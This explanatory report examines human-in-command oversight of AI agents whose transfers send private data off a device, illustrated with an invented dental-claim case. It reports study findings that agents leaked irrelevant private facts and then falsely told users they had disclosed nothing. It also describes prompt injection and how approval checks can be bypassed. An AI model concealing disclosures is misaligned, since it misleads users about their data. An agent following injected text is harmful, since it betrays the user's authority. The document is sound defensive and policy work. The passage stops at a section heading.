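# Human-in-command oversight of AI agents that send data off a device

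## How an AI agent comes to send data off a device

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps toward a goal, with tools such as files, browsers and email. People use agents to answer mail, fill in forms, book travel and write software. Most of this work requires private data, and much of it involves sending some of that data to someone else. An outbound transfer is any transfer of data from the user's device to another party, including the company that runs the agent's model. One approach to controlling these transfers is human-in-command oversight, the principle that people decide whether, when and how to use an agent and can overrule it.

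Take an invented case. Someone tells the agent on their laptop to file a dental claim, and gives it access to a folder that holds an invoice, a letter from the dentist in a foreign language, and a bank statement. The agent's model runs in the cloud. In the course of the task the agent may:

- (a) send pages from the folder to the cloud model;
- (b) send the invoice and the user's policy number to the insurer;
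- (c) send the letter to an online translation service;
- (d) send an error report to its maker.

The user asked for roughly (b). Nobody asked for the other three, and the user may never learn of them. The claim does not need the bank statement, which happens to be in the same folder.

### One step of the agent's work

An agent has two main parts: a language model and the software around it, which developers call the harness. The model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or reach a website, but the harness can. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often host the model remotely while the harness runs on the user's own machine, with access to its files.

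A step begins when the harness gives the model its context, which is all the information it has at that point: the user's request, a description of the available tools, and the results of earlier steps. The model then proposes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies details such as which file to open or which page to load. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model either proposes another call or stops. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for agents in general. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in browser agents, which operate a web browser for the user: the software describes the current page to the model, receives an action, performs it on the page, and repeats or exits.

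In the dental case, the user typed one sentence, but the agent might take at least six steps to carry it out. It might list the folder, open the invoice and the letter, find that it cannot submit the letter as it stands, look for a translation, load the insurer's claim page and fill in the form.

Surapani and colleagues treat the tool call as the natural place to check whether an agent has permission to act, because that is where a plan becomes an action with outside effects. This seems right for transfers (b) and (c), which are tool calls. It fits (a) less well, because the call to the model is part of the process that produces tool calls.

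### The routes by which data leaves

Data can leave the device through calls to a cloud-hosted model, tool and web requests, messages, uploads, synchronisation, and reports to the agent's maker.

When an agent uses a cloud model, the first data to leave the device goes to the model's provider. An agent asked to send an invoice to an insurer has to open documents to find the invoice, and whatever it opens generally goes to the provider in the next step. A bank statement opened during the search may therefore be on the provider's servers before the agent contacts the insurer or does anything else the user would recognise as sending. A check on tool calls would catch this only if it treated opening a file as transmitting it.

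Most commercial agents appear to work this way. Of the eight popular browser agents that Ukani and colleagues tested in 2025, seven supported only models that run off the device. The exception, Browser Use, gave people the choice. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs on the user's computer but sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Data usage*. Encryption protects them in transit but does not hide them from the provider, whose model has to process them. Anthropic keeps consumers' data for 30 days, or for five years if the user has agreed to its use in improving models.

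Some agents also send images. ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browser agent, works from screenshots of its browser window, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. These screenshots contain whatever is on the page. Even a chat program without an agent can upload data earlier than its user expects. In ChatGPT Classic, the older Mac app, a screenshot taken in the app can start uploading before the user sends the message, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*.

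Running the model on the device closes this route and leaves the others open. Tool and web requests are probably the hardest of them to notice. A search query contains whatever words the agent put in it, and a translation request contains the whole letter. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, treats calls to internet tools as partial outputs to the outside world. The agent does not address them to its user, so the user may not see them, although they can contain personal data. (The guide covers organisations and leaves out domestic use, but its description of the technology holds for a private laptop too.)

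A single web request can also produce more than one transfer. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a list of unsafe sites. It does not send the full address or the page's contents for this check, and users can switch the check off. Anthropic therefore learns which sites the agent is about to visit when the check is on, even if the customer gets the model from another company.

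When people think of an agent sending data, they usually think of messages and uploads, such as an email, a completed form, or a file placed in shared storage. The number of recipients depends on the tool. Stanley and colleagues note that saving a file to a cloud drive reveals it to the storage company, while emailing it reveals it to both the email provider and the addressee. A user who approves "email the invoice to the insurer" has therefore accepted two recipients, the email provider and the insurer, though most people no longer think of the provider as one.

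Synchronisation can send data off a device without the agent deciding to send it. If the agent saves a translated letter in a folder that a cloud service mirrors, the service uploads a copy. The record of the agent's work can also leave the device without such a decision. The desktop version of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, can use local files with the user's permission. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, the company may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally.

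Reports to the maker cover crash logs, usage statistics and feedback. How much personal data they contain depends on what the maker chose to log. When customers connect Claude Code directly to Anthropic's own model service, the software by default sends usage metrics to Anthropic and error logs to Sentry, a separate company. Anthropic says the metrics contain no code or file paths. The feedback command, however, uploads the full conversation history. In the dental case, report (d) might contain only a version number and a fault code, or it might include a passage from the letter that the software failed to process.

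An app can send operational data, such as crash reports, separately from its calls to the model, so blocking one does not block the other. Some organisations run Anthropic's desktop app with a model hosted by Google, Amazon or Microsoft, so that conversation content goes only to their chosen host. According to Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress*, the app still sends operational data to Anthropic unless someone turns this off.

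Companies other than the agent's maker may also receive data. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) recorded the network traffic of 20 AI chatbots during ordinary chats and found that they contacted internet domains belonging to 47 outside owners. Only Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted none. The study tested chatbots, not agents, but some companies, including OpenAI, offer both through the same website and app. A contact does not by itself show how much of a conversation was sent. The study also found that Microsoft Copilot sends its analytics traffic through Copilot's own web address, so a list of the domains a program contacts can understate how many services receive the data.

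### Agents that run on the provider's computers

Some consumer agents hardly use the device at all. On the web or a phone, ChatGPT Work runs entirely in the cloud and cannot directly reach files on the user's computer, so the user uploads them or connects an account. It can also operate a browser on a remote machine. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser can fill in forms and keep working after the user leaves the conversation, though OpenAI designed it to ask before it makes commitments or does things that are hard to undo. When the browser launched in July 2026, it stopped at any page that required a login. By August it could sign in to websites and keep working with the user's computer switched off, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*.

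An agent can also run in the cloud and still reach folders on the user's computer. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can do this when the desktop app is open and connected, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

If a cloud agent handled the dental claim, the user would upload the three documents once, and the provider's machines would then send data to the insurer and the translation service. Network monitoring software on the laptop would detect the upload but could not see what the insurer or the translation service later received. Those later transfers could be controlled only by the provider or through the permissions the user grants at the start.

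### What changes when the agent chooses

Before there were agents, programmers decided in advance what background transfers such as crash reports contained and where they went. For most other transfers, a person picked the file, typed the address and pressed the button. With an agent, the user names a goal, and the agent chooses what data to send, to whom and when. The person with the dental claim never chose a translation service, and may not have known that the letter needed translating.

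The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, links this to how people phrase tasks. Older automation required a programmer to spell out each step, while a language model accepts a loose description and fills in the rest. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO forecasts that more capable agents may use personal information in ways the person concerned would not anticipate, seek out new information without that person's knowledge, or reuse information collected for another purpose.

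The AEPD compares an agent that arranges a business trip with an office assistant or a travel agency doing the same job, and holds that the basic data protection analysis is the same for all three. That is a fair point about the law, but in practice people delegate to an assistant because they trust the assistant to know what to keep back, and the results of testing agents on this are discouraging.

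*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, giving them a mix of relevant and irrelevant facts about the user. An agent looking for glucose test strips would need to know about the user's diabetes but not about a recent divorce. Across 1,080 runs, with no attacker involved, the agents regularly disclosed irrelevant facts, five times as often through clicks, scrolling and navigation as through typed text. An agent can reveal a divorce by typing the word into the search box or by clicking on a filter that mentions it. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant facts beforehand improved task success by up to 17.9%. The researchers planted the irrelevant facts, used OpenAI models that are now old (o3, o4-mini and gpt-4o), and relied on another language model to detect the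 less obvious disclosures, so the exact counts call for some caution.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learned a private fact on one website and then completed a task on another. In one scenario, the agent reads in a trade union's list that the user is a member, and later registers the user for a community event. The event page offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without any organisation. Every option completes the task, and the user has told the agent not to give websites any personal details. Across the benchmark, agents that held a private fact chose the option that revealed it in 61.1% of sessions. Some of these choices could reflect a fixed preference for one option, so the researchers also ran sessions without the private fact to separate out that effect. They gave each possible secret its own option on the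 test pages, which ordinary websites seldom do, so 61.1% is not an estimate of how often agents leak private facts in everyday use.

These results suggest that an agent can send data off a device without sending a document. An agent that had read the bank statement could disclose some of its contents just by ticking a box on the insurer's form. The user cannot rely on the agent's own account afterwards either. Shahriar and colleagues found that in 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message wrongly assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

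An agent may also send data because of something a third party has written. In prompt injection, the agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. Surapani and colleagues regard this as a failure of authorisation, in which the agent uses the authority the user gave it to act on untrusted content. The resulting transfer can go through the same tools and logins as one the user wanted, so permission to use email or a browser does not show that the user wanted any particular message sent.

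## What human-in-command means and how it differs from human-in-the-loop

Human-in-command is a principle about who holds power over an AI system, while human-in-the-loop describes a person's place in the system's operation. People often confuse the two, partly because the same person can be both in command and in the loop. The difference matters for an agent that sends data, because a user can approve many transfers without having any say in what the agent may read or where it may send the data.

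### From a committee's opinion to a definition

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society organisations. On 31 May 2017 it adopted *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion written on its own initiative about how AI affects the single market, production, consumption, employment and society. Catelijne Muller of the committee's Workers' Group was the rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. In the EESC's press release, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, she called for "a human-in-command approach to AI", in which "people retain control over these machines at all times".

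Besides technical control, Muller wanted people to be in command of "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which tasks they hand over to AI and whether they accept AI that may endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy. Most of her examples are choices for a whole society, such as whether machines should provide care or make medical decisions, but the choice about privacy also applies fairly easily to one person with one laptop.

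A year later, in June 2018, she used the phrase more narrowly. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, she argued that people should make high-risk decisions themselves, possibly with a machine's help. A machine could make other decisions if a human could explain its reasons, which was what she meant by a human being "in command". The definition that followed in 2019 does not require a human to be able to explain the machine's reasons.

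By then the European Commission was setting up an expert group on AI. According to EU Reporter, Muller said that the plan fully took on board the requests in the 2017 opinion, including one for a pan-European ethical code. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) says that the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence started work in June 2018, with ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations to write. In a position paper of January 2019, the EESC again asked for a guarantee of a human-in-command approach. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments on the draft. The European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists human oversight under the first of seven requirements and names three ways to achieve it: human-in-the-loop,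 human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The group probably took the term "human-in-command" from the EESC, which had been using it in public for almost two years.

### The three definitions

The guidelines define the three approaches as follows.

- Human-in-the-loop is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group immediately added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
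- Human-on-the-loop is "the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system", together with "monitoring the system's operation".
- Human-in-command has two parts. One is "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", which for the group includes its "broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact". The other is the "ability to decide when and how to use the system in any particular situation".

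The group gave three examples of command: people can choose not to use an AI system in a given case, decide how much discretion humans keep while it runs, and make sure that someone can override its decisions. The first is Muller's "if", which has therefore moved from the core of the idea to an example. Command still seems to require the option to refuse, though, because a person who has to use a system every time does not decide when to use it.

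The Commission reprinted the definitions on the same day in a footnote to its communication *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in almost identical wording but with one difference that matters for agents. The guidelines, whose text Pratesi and Siebert reproduce in *Human Agency and Oversight*, define human-in-the-loop as a capability for intervention, while the Commission's footnote refers only to human intervention in every decision cycle. Someone who could step in at every cycle but seldom does is still in the loop under the guidelines, whereas the Commission's wording requires the person to act each time. Approval prompts fit the Commission's version better, because the agent waits until the person answers. The warning that such intervention is often neither possible nor desirable also makes more sense with that version, because a capability that nobody has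 to use takes little time.

Neither text defines a decision cycle for an agent, which is unsurprising for 2019. The term most naturally means one step of the agent's work. On that reading, the dental claim has at least six cycles, and a longer task could have hundreds. The call to a cloud model falls between cycles, so it would get no prompt of its own.

The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission pointed out when it published them, but regulators still use their definitions. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, repeated them in a December 2025 guide to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The English version of the guide uses the term "human command" for human-in-command.

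### What each approach leaves to the person

The table below applies the definitions to an agent that sends data.

| | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-in-command |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | Whether one proposed action goes ahead | How the system works, and whether to interrupt it | Whether to use the agent, for what, within which limits, and when to overrule it |
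| When | During the task, before each action | During design, then while the system runs | Before the task, and later whenever the limits need changing |
| How often | At every decision cycle | Rarely, but with continuous watching | As often as the person chooses, possibly once for many transfers |
| What the person must know | What this action sends, and to whom | What normal operation looks like, and how to stop it | What the agent can read, where data can go, and what happens without a further question |

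The last row probably matters most. A person in the loop needs detailed knowledge of one action at a time, while a person in command needs general knowledge of the whole arrangement, including transfers that never appear as actions of the agent, such as error reports. Both kinds of knowledge are hard to acquire. Someone in the loop can misjudge a single transfer, whereas someone in command can misunderstand a setting that governs all of them.

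Human-in-command oversight can include approving individual transfers. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) read the three definitions as layers. A person in the loop can steer the system, a person on the loop can also watch it, and a person in command can do both and also switch the system off or decide whether anyone builds it. On this reading, a person in command of an agent may well use that authority to require approval for certain transfers, such as those containing medical records, and then work in the loop when answering the approval prompts.

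However, approving transfers does not by itself put a person in command. A company might choose the agent, the cloud model, the folders the agent can read and the permitted recipients, while the agent asks an employee to confirm every transfer. The employee is in the loop and can stop a particular email. But the company is in command, because the employee cannot remove a folder or a recipient, switch to another model, or do the work without the agent.

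*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), supports this distinction. The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says that people often wrongly assume human operators have the authority to decide. One of its examples is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS also argues that a process is in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it.

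A person can also be in command without being in the loop. Someone who allows an agent to send invoices to one insurer, and nothing else to anyone, has already decided about every transfer the agent can make. If software enforces that decision, the person is in command of the transfers without having to approve each one.

### Conflicting uses of the terms

*Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from the testing and certification company SGS and the research centre Know-Center, uses human-in-command in a different sense from the 2019 one. It treats the term as another name for human autonomy, meaning that a person is actively involved in all of a system's decisions. It gives human-in-command a "very high task load", above that of human-in-the-loop, where a person takes part in only an essential share of the decisions. Its examples are operating a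 calculator, correcting grammar and translating a specific text in a translation app. In this sense, the person with the dental claim would be in command of the translation only if they pasted the letter into the app themselves.

The same white paper also describes human-in-command as supervising an AI system's operation and deployment status, which is much closer to the guidelines. A customer who had read that human-in-command means involvement in all decisions would expect such an agent to ask more questions than a human-in-the-loop one, while a customer who had read the guidelines might expect fewer. Kopeinik and colleagues acknowledge that the field's terms are vague and that their various meanings usually conflict.

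*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) starts closer to the guidelines, with humans as the ultimate authority over a system's objectives. Its example is a clinical trial researcher who reviews an AI system's safety predictions and approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. This is hard to distinguish from its example of human-in-the-loop, in which a researcher reviews the system's selection of trial participants. The paper also ties oversight to risk, with human-on-the-loop for low-risk systems and human-in-the-loop for medium- or high-risk ones. That may help an organisation decide how closely to watch a system, but it can also give the impression that human-in-command is the highest level of supervision. In the 2019 sense, a person can be in command of an agent at any level of supervision.

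For outbound transfers, the 2019 meaning of human-in-command is the more useful of the two because it provides a term for the power to set the limits. Under the other meaning, a person takes part in every decision, which differs from human-in-the-loop only in requiring more work.

### Where the terms came from

Some of the confusion is old. Anderson and Fort searched archives for early uses of these phrases and found that human-in-the-loop comes from military control engineering. The earliest distinct published use they found is in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report, but the idea appears in work by Birmingham and Taylor from 1954. Engineers were trying to make missile fire-control systems precise and stable, and the human operator was one part of the circuit. Because people adapt, they could cover up design flaws, but they were also very hard to describe mathematically. Birmingham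 therefore wanted the task left to the operator to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier" wherever practicable, and he thought engineers should replace people with mechanical parts when feasible.

Human-in-the-loop then took on other meanings. By the 1990s, writers were using it for people trained by a simulation, people who train a machine-learning algorithm, and any human involvement. The meaning of human-on-the-loop also varied. The first use Anderson and Fort found, from 2000, concerns touch-based devices, and a later one concerns people who monitor the planning of drone missions. They date human-in-command to the 2019 guidelines, with a footnote on unpublished online uses from 2017. The EESC's opinion is also from 2017, so the phrase was in use before the expert group existed.

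Anderson and Fort argue that these terms combine two conflicting assumptions. One is that the human is a component that engineers should remove once a machine can do the same job. The other is that the human is an overseer who stands outside the system and is responsible for it. The guidelines treat the human as an overseer without mentioning the view of the human as a component, which Anderson and Fort think persists.

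Anderson and Fort's point applies well to approval prompts. Software that cannot continue without a click has a human component, and if the click is almost always "yes", the obvious engineering improvement is to remove that step. Whether the person is also an overseer depends on what else they can do. Anderson and Fort give the example of a safety driver in a self-driving car who can press a red button to stop it. They write that the driver counts as in command under the 2019 definition but is "not 'really' in command" in the way that someone who had helped to develop the algorithm would be.

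One proposal would replace these terms with a scale that rates how far people take part in the communities that make a technology. This is less helpful for overseeing agents that send data off a device. Very few people will ever help build the agent on their laptop, but the rest still have an interest in where it sends their dental records.

### Whether anyone can test the principle

Anderson and Fort also object that human-in-command is too general to put into practice. It covers so many possible problems that an engineer who is told to design a system around it has little to act on. Even the power to switch the system off, which seems simple, stops working when the AI is deeply integrated into something else, such as a factory's production line. They think the term gives people a false sense of security.

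The EESC's own debates lend some support to this, because both sides have cited the human-in-command principle, so it does little to settle an argument about legislation. In its opinion on the proposed AI Act, the EESC cited its "long advocated" human-in-command approach when asking for additions to the law. The committee later adopted an opinion on AI and work by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions. Its Employers' Group opposed that text and cited the same principle, as the EESC reported. The employers wanted the EU to rely on existing law, and their president argued that enforcing it would ensure that people follow the principle, according to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*.

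The objection seems correct for the definition as a whole, but it is weaker for a narrow task. Even if there is no way to test whether society is in command of AI, there can be a test of whether a particular person is in command of the data that leaves a particular device. The five conditions below are a proposed test, derived in this report from the 2019 definition. The expert group neither wrote nor endorsed them.

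1. Each transfer traces to a person's decision. Someone allowed that specific transfer, or set a rule that covers it. This follows from the ability to decide when and how to use the system. To check it, pick any transfer from a network log and look for the decision behind it. A setting that the maker switched on and the user never saw is not a decision by the user.
2. The person can see what left, to whom and why. This follows from the capability to oversee the system's overall activity. The check is to compare the record that the person sees with the traffic that actually left the device. The agent's own summary is not enough, given how often agents in the tests by Shahriar and colleagues denied a disclosure they had made.
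3. The person can narrow or withdraw permission. This follows from the examples about levels of discretion and overriding. The check is to withdraw a permission in the middle of a task and see whether the next transfer that depends on it fails.
4. The agent cannot widen its own permission. The definition does not mention this, but the other powers mean little without it, because limits that an agent can edit are only suggestions. The check is to tell the agent to add a recipient, both directly and through a prompt injection, and see whether the new recipient can receive anything.
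5. The person can decline to use the agent. This is the first of the guidelines' own examples. The check is whether the person can switch the agent off and still get the job done in some other way, such as by filling in the insurer's form by hand.

The employee in the earlier example passes only some of these checks. Every transfer can be traced to a click, and the agent may be unable to change its own permissions, but the employee cannot narrow the general permissions or decline to use the agent.

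The five conditions are a minimum, and a person could meet them all and still decide carelessly. The first is open to abuse, since a rule such as "send anything to anyone" technically covers every transfer. The list also leaves out economic and societal impact, which the guidelines include in a system's overall activity, so Anderson and Fort's objection still applies to that part of the definition.

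The production-line problem is less serious here because blocking one recipient is a much smaller step than shutting down an agent, and it usually just stalls a task. But the user needs separate controls for separate transfers. If the only control is an off switch, the user must either accept every transfer or stop using the agent.

### Why overruling has to come before the transfer

The 2019 definition includes the ability to override a decision, but it does not specify when the override must happen. Many automated decisions can be overridden later. A bank can reconsider a loan it refused, and an exams regulator can correct a grade, even if some harm has occurred in the meantime.

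A transfer is different because it creates a copy that someone else holds. The sender can ask the recipient to delete it, but usually can't check that they have. By then the recipient may have backed it up, passed it on or read it, and nobody can delete what a person has learned. The EESC's 2019 position paper describes how household appliances, toys, cars and phones send personal data to their makers' cloud platforms, where it is then sold to third parties. Each sale adds another holder whom the original owner would have to find and persuade to delete it.

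Recalling sent data sometimes works, but it depends on luck or the recipient's goodwill, so a system of control cannot rely on it. The owner of a shared link may disable it before anyone opens it, or a stranger who receives a misdirected email may delete it unread. The Commission's 2019 communication asked for systems to make unintended consequences reversible "where possible", but reversal is often impossible once data has left the device.

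Overruling therefore has to take effect before the data leaves the device. The EDPS similarly regards the time before an output takes effect as the critical window for a human operator to prevent harm from automated decisions about people, such as decisions on welfare benefits. With a cloud model, the data leaves at about the time the agent opens a file, which is earlier than most users would expect.

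The window for stopping a transfer is also very short. Software can send a web request in less time than a person watching the screen needs to read a line of text. So either the transfer has to wait for the person, or the person has to decide beforehand in a form the software can apply. Either arrangement can satisfy the first condition, but a stop button alone provides neither. Records and withdrawal of permission are still useful after a transfer. A user who learns that a bank statement has gone to the wrong company can warn the bank and block that company in future, but the company still has the statement.

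### The dental claim under each mode

Suppose the agent handling the dental claim runs in strict human-in-the-loop mode and asks before every tool call. The user gets at least six prompts. The prompt about the translation service is valuable because the user learns, in time to refuse, that the letter is about to go to a company they did not choose. The prompts about opening files are less helpful. Opening the letter sounds harmless, but with a cloud model, approving it also sends the letter to the model's provider. If the agent asks to open the bank statement while looking for the invoice, a hurried user may approve that too. The error report produces no prompt because it is not a tool call.

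In a human-on-the-loop mode, the agent works without asking while the user watches a list of its steps. The maker has already designed the system, so only the monitoring half of the definition applies to a home user. They may have time to catch a mistake in the claim, since the agent has to fill in the form before submitting it, and a wrong policy number could be visible for a few seconds. They will probably be too late to stop the letter from being shared, because by the time the translation appears in the list, the service already has the text, and the provider of the cloud model had it before that.

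In a human-in-command arrangement, the user makes most of the decisions before the agent starts. They first decide whether to use an agent at all, since filling in the insurance form by hand might take 15 minutes. If they go ahead, they move the bank statement out of the folder and decide whether to let the cloud provider see dental records or use a model that runs on the laptop. They allow the insurer as a recipient and switch off error reports. The agent then sends the invoice and policy number to the insurer without prompting the user, who has already approved that transfer.

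The letter is a harder case because the user did not know it needed translating and so made no decision about a translation service. Under the first condition, the agent may not send the letter to one. The agent can ask, which puts the user in the loop for that one transfer, or it can leave the letter out and report that the claim is incomplete. Once the insurer has paid, the user can check the record of what data left the device and remove the insurer from the list.

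This arrangement gives the user the most control but also requires the most knowledge. The user has to know that the model runs in the cloud, that the app sends error reports, and that the agent can read everything in the folder. Many people know none of this when they type a one-sentence request. A clear question just before the letter leaves the device might serve them better than a page of settings they do not understand.

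## The view that a person should approve each transfer

On this view, no data should leave the device until a person has seen and approved that particular transfer. This applies even if the user has already chosen the agent, its folders and its accounts.

The case for having a person approve each transfer starts from the difficulty of taking back data that someone else holds, which makes wrongly allowing a transfer much worse than wrongly refusing one. A user who wrongly refuses to send the dentist's letter to a translation service can send it the next day, and the claim is a day late, but they can do almost nothing after wrongly allowing it.

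Whether a transfer is proper also often depends on facts that only the user knows. For example, the letter might mention a medicine that the patient has not told their family about, and a cousin might work at the translation company. The agent could not learn this from the folder or its instructions. The user could explain it to the agent, but if the agent runs on a cloud model, the explanation would itself leave the device. A user who is asked to approve the transfer can refuse without giving a reason.

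Finally, approving each transfer ties a person to it, which a general permission to use email cannot do. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems. A log of approvals would fill much of that gap for the transfers it covers.

### Who asks for it

Two data protection regulators recommended something close to this in 2026, though neither asked for approval of literally every transfer.

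In August, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD (2026), advised organisations in *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI* to keep a human in the loop, with final control, where an agent's decisions may significantly affect individuals. Its examples include "approving the transmission of personal data to third parties", permanently deleting personal data and changing a system's configuration. The PCPD extends five of its nine recommendations to individual users, but not this one. One of those five recommends keeping a human in the loop for decisions with a significant impact but does not mention transfers, so the person with the dental claim gets only general advice.

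Spain's AEPD recommended in February that, where necessary, organisations add controls requiring "express actions by the user" for communications to third parties and for mass transfers of data. "Express" presumably rules out treating silence as consent. The AEPD also lists sending communications, permanent deletion and payments as irreversible actions, and suggests that designers require human approval before them. Users could also set their own limits, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

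The AEPD's guide also gives a security reason, based on the Rule of 2, a rule of thumb from browser security. Under the rule, an agent is too dangerous if it processes material from uncontrolled sources, has access to sensitive information, and acts automatically. A person should therefore supervise the actions of any agent that has the first two properties. The dental agent reads web pages that strangers wrote and has the user's medical records, so the rule would require supervision of what it sends. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity, and the rule would still allow an agent that reads only trusted material to send data unsupervised.

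### How software holds a transfer and releases it

Approval prompts are already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a survey from May 2026, examined approval in 15 systems and found that most request it for individual commands or calls. For example, Claude Code requests approval to run commands on the computer, and ChatGPT Actions requests approval to call outside services.

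The software around the model has to request the person's approval. If the model controls when approval is requested, a prompt injection that makes it send a file can also make it skip the request. So the software intercepts the tool call after the model proposes it and before any data leaves the device.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put this check. A check next to the model takes few resources and can inspect the proposed call, but a call that takes another path bypasses it. A check at the receiving service is hard to bypass but often has access only to a valid login. A wrapper around the email or web tool falls between these, since it can reliably identify the recipient but not what led the agent to choose it. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several checks. For approvals, the wrapper seems the natural starting point, because the person probably most needs to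 know the recipient, and an outbound gateway can catch traffic that bypasses the wrapper.

The software then has to hold the call unchanged until the person decides. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a way to do this in business software. When a call needs approval, the system saves a complete snapshot of it, including the tool, its parameters and a risk assessment. It suspends that part of the agent's work and sends a request to the approver. If the approver agrees, the system reloads the snapshot and continues from the same point, so the agent cannot swap in a different file in the meantime. If the approver refuses, the agent gets a structured denial with the reasons.

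The agent can do other work while it waits for approval. In the dental case, it could fill in the rest of the insurer's form. But it might also paste sentences from the letter into a search engine to translate them, so every route out of the device needs the same hold. The user should be able to refuse a transfer without giving a reason, because the reason can also be sensitive. If the user types "I don't want them to know about the implant", a cloud-based agent sends that to the model's provider. If nobody answers the request, the data should stay on the device.

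Next, the software builds the prompt from the saved call, because the agent's description of a transfer may be wrong. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) includes test cases in which the agent describes a transfer to the recipient the user requested, but the actual request specifies a different one.

The person's approval must apply only to that payload and recipient. The software can enforce this with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the data that in practice changes if any part of the data changes. It computes a hash of the payload and recipient when it shows the prompt, and again just before it releases the data. If the two hashes differ, it shows the prompt again. Approval to send the letter to one translation company then does not cover a second letter, an extra address in the copy line, or a redirect to another company's server. Each approval should also work only once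 and expire if unused, since a user who agreed on Monday may have found another translator by Friday.

Finally, the software logs the decision. Surapani and colleagues want the log to include the original task, the authority behind the call, its inputs and outputs, the approval status, and links to the material that influenced it. The PCPD suggests a similar list that includes times and the data the agent accessed. The log should record refusals as well as approvals, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

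The log is good evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of what the person meant. Surapani and colleagues note that a digital signature can prove that the holder of a particular key approved something, but not that a human understood and intended the effect. They regard that as an open problem that more cryptography will not solve. They also warn that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers. For the dental claim, recording the file's name and hash would be safer than keeping another copy of the letter.

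### What the prompt has to show

A prompt for the translation transfer might read:

> The agent wants to use the web tool to continue your task. Allow this action? Yes / No

The user learns almost nothing from this. They might reasonably assume that the agent is going to open the insurer's website. Surapani and colleagues argue that asking "Allow this action?" recreates a known security problem, the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Here the person is the deputy, because they approve the action without seeing what their authority will be used for.

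They say a useful prompt shows the operation, the destination, the details of the call, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request, and the limits of what the user delegated. It also offers more choices than yes or no, such as approving once, narrowing the permission or editing the call. The survey of 15 systems found that some, including ChatGPT Actions, offer only allow or deny.

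A better prompt for the same transfer could look like the one below. The right-hand column, which the user would not see, shows where each line comes from. The company is invented.

| What the user sees | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| Send a document to a company you have not used before? | The held call and the log of earlier approvals |
| To: Acme Translate (full web address shown) | The destination in the held call |
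| Document: letter from your dentist, both pages, with a link to the exact text | The payload in the held call |
| Includes your name, date of birth and treatment details | An automatic scan, which can miss things |
| You asked the agent to: "File my dental claim" | The user's original request |
| Before this, the agent read: your invoice, the letter, the insurer's claim page | The harness's record of the task |
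| The agent's explanation: "The insurer needs this letter in English" | The model, so possibly wrong |
| You may not be able to get this back after sending | A fixed warning for transfers to other parties |
| Send once / Remove my name and date of birth, then send / Use a different service / Don't send | Options built into the software |

Some lines are more reliable than others. The software can report the destination and the payload exactly. It can also list what the agent read, but identifying which of those texts caused the request is much harder. It has little information about what Acme Translate will do with the letter, such as how long the company keeps documents or whether it passes them to another company. The user may care about that more than anything else in the table, but would have to look it up.

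Some payloads are also hard to recognise as disclosures. In the trade union test by Shahriar and colleagues, an accurate prompt would show the union's name in a registration form, but the user would still have to realise that choosing this option reveals their membership.

The better prompt is also several times as long as the poor one. A user might read it properly once or twice during a dental claim, but probably not forty times a day. Surapani and colleagues would keep such prompts for decisions that matter, because users who see too many start approving them mechanically, which is known as approval fatigue.

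### When an answer counts as a decision

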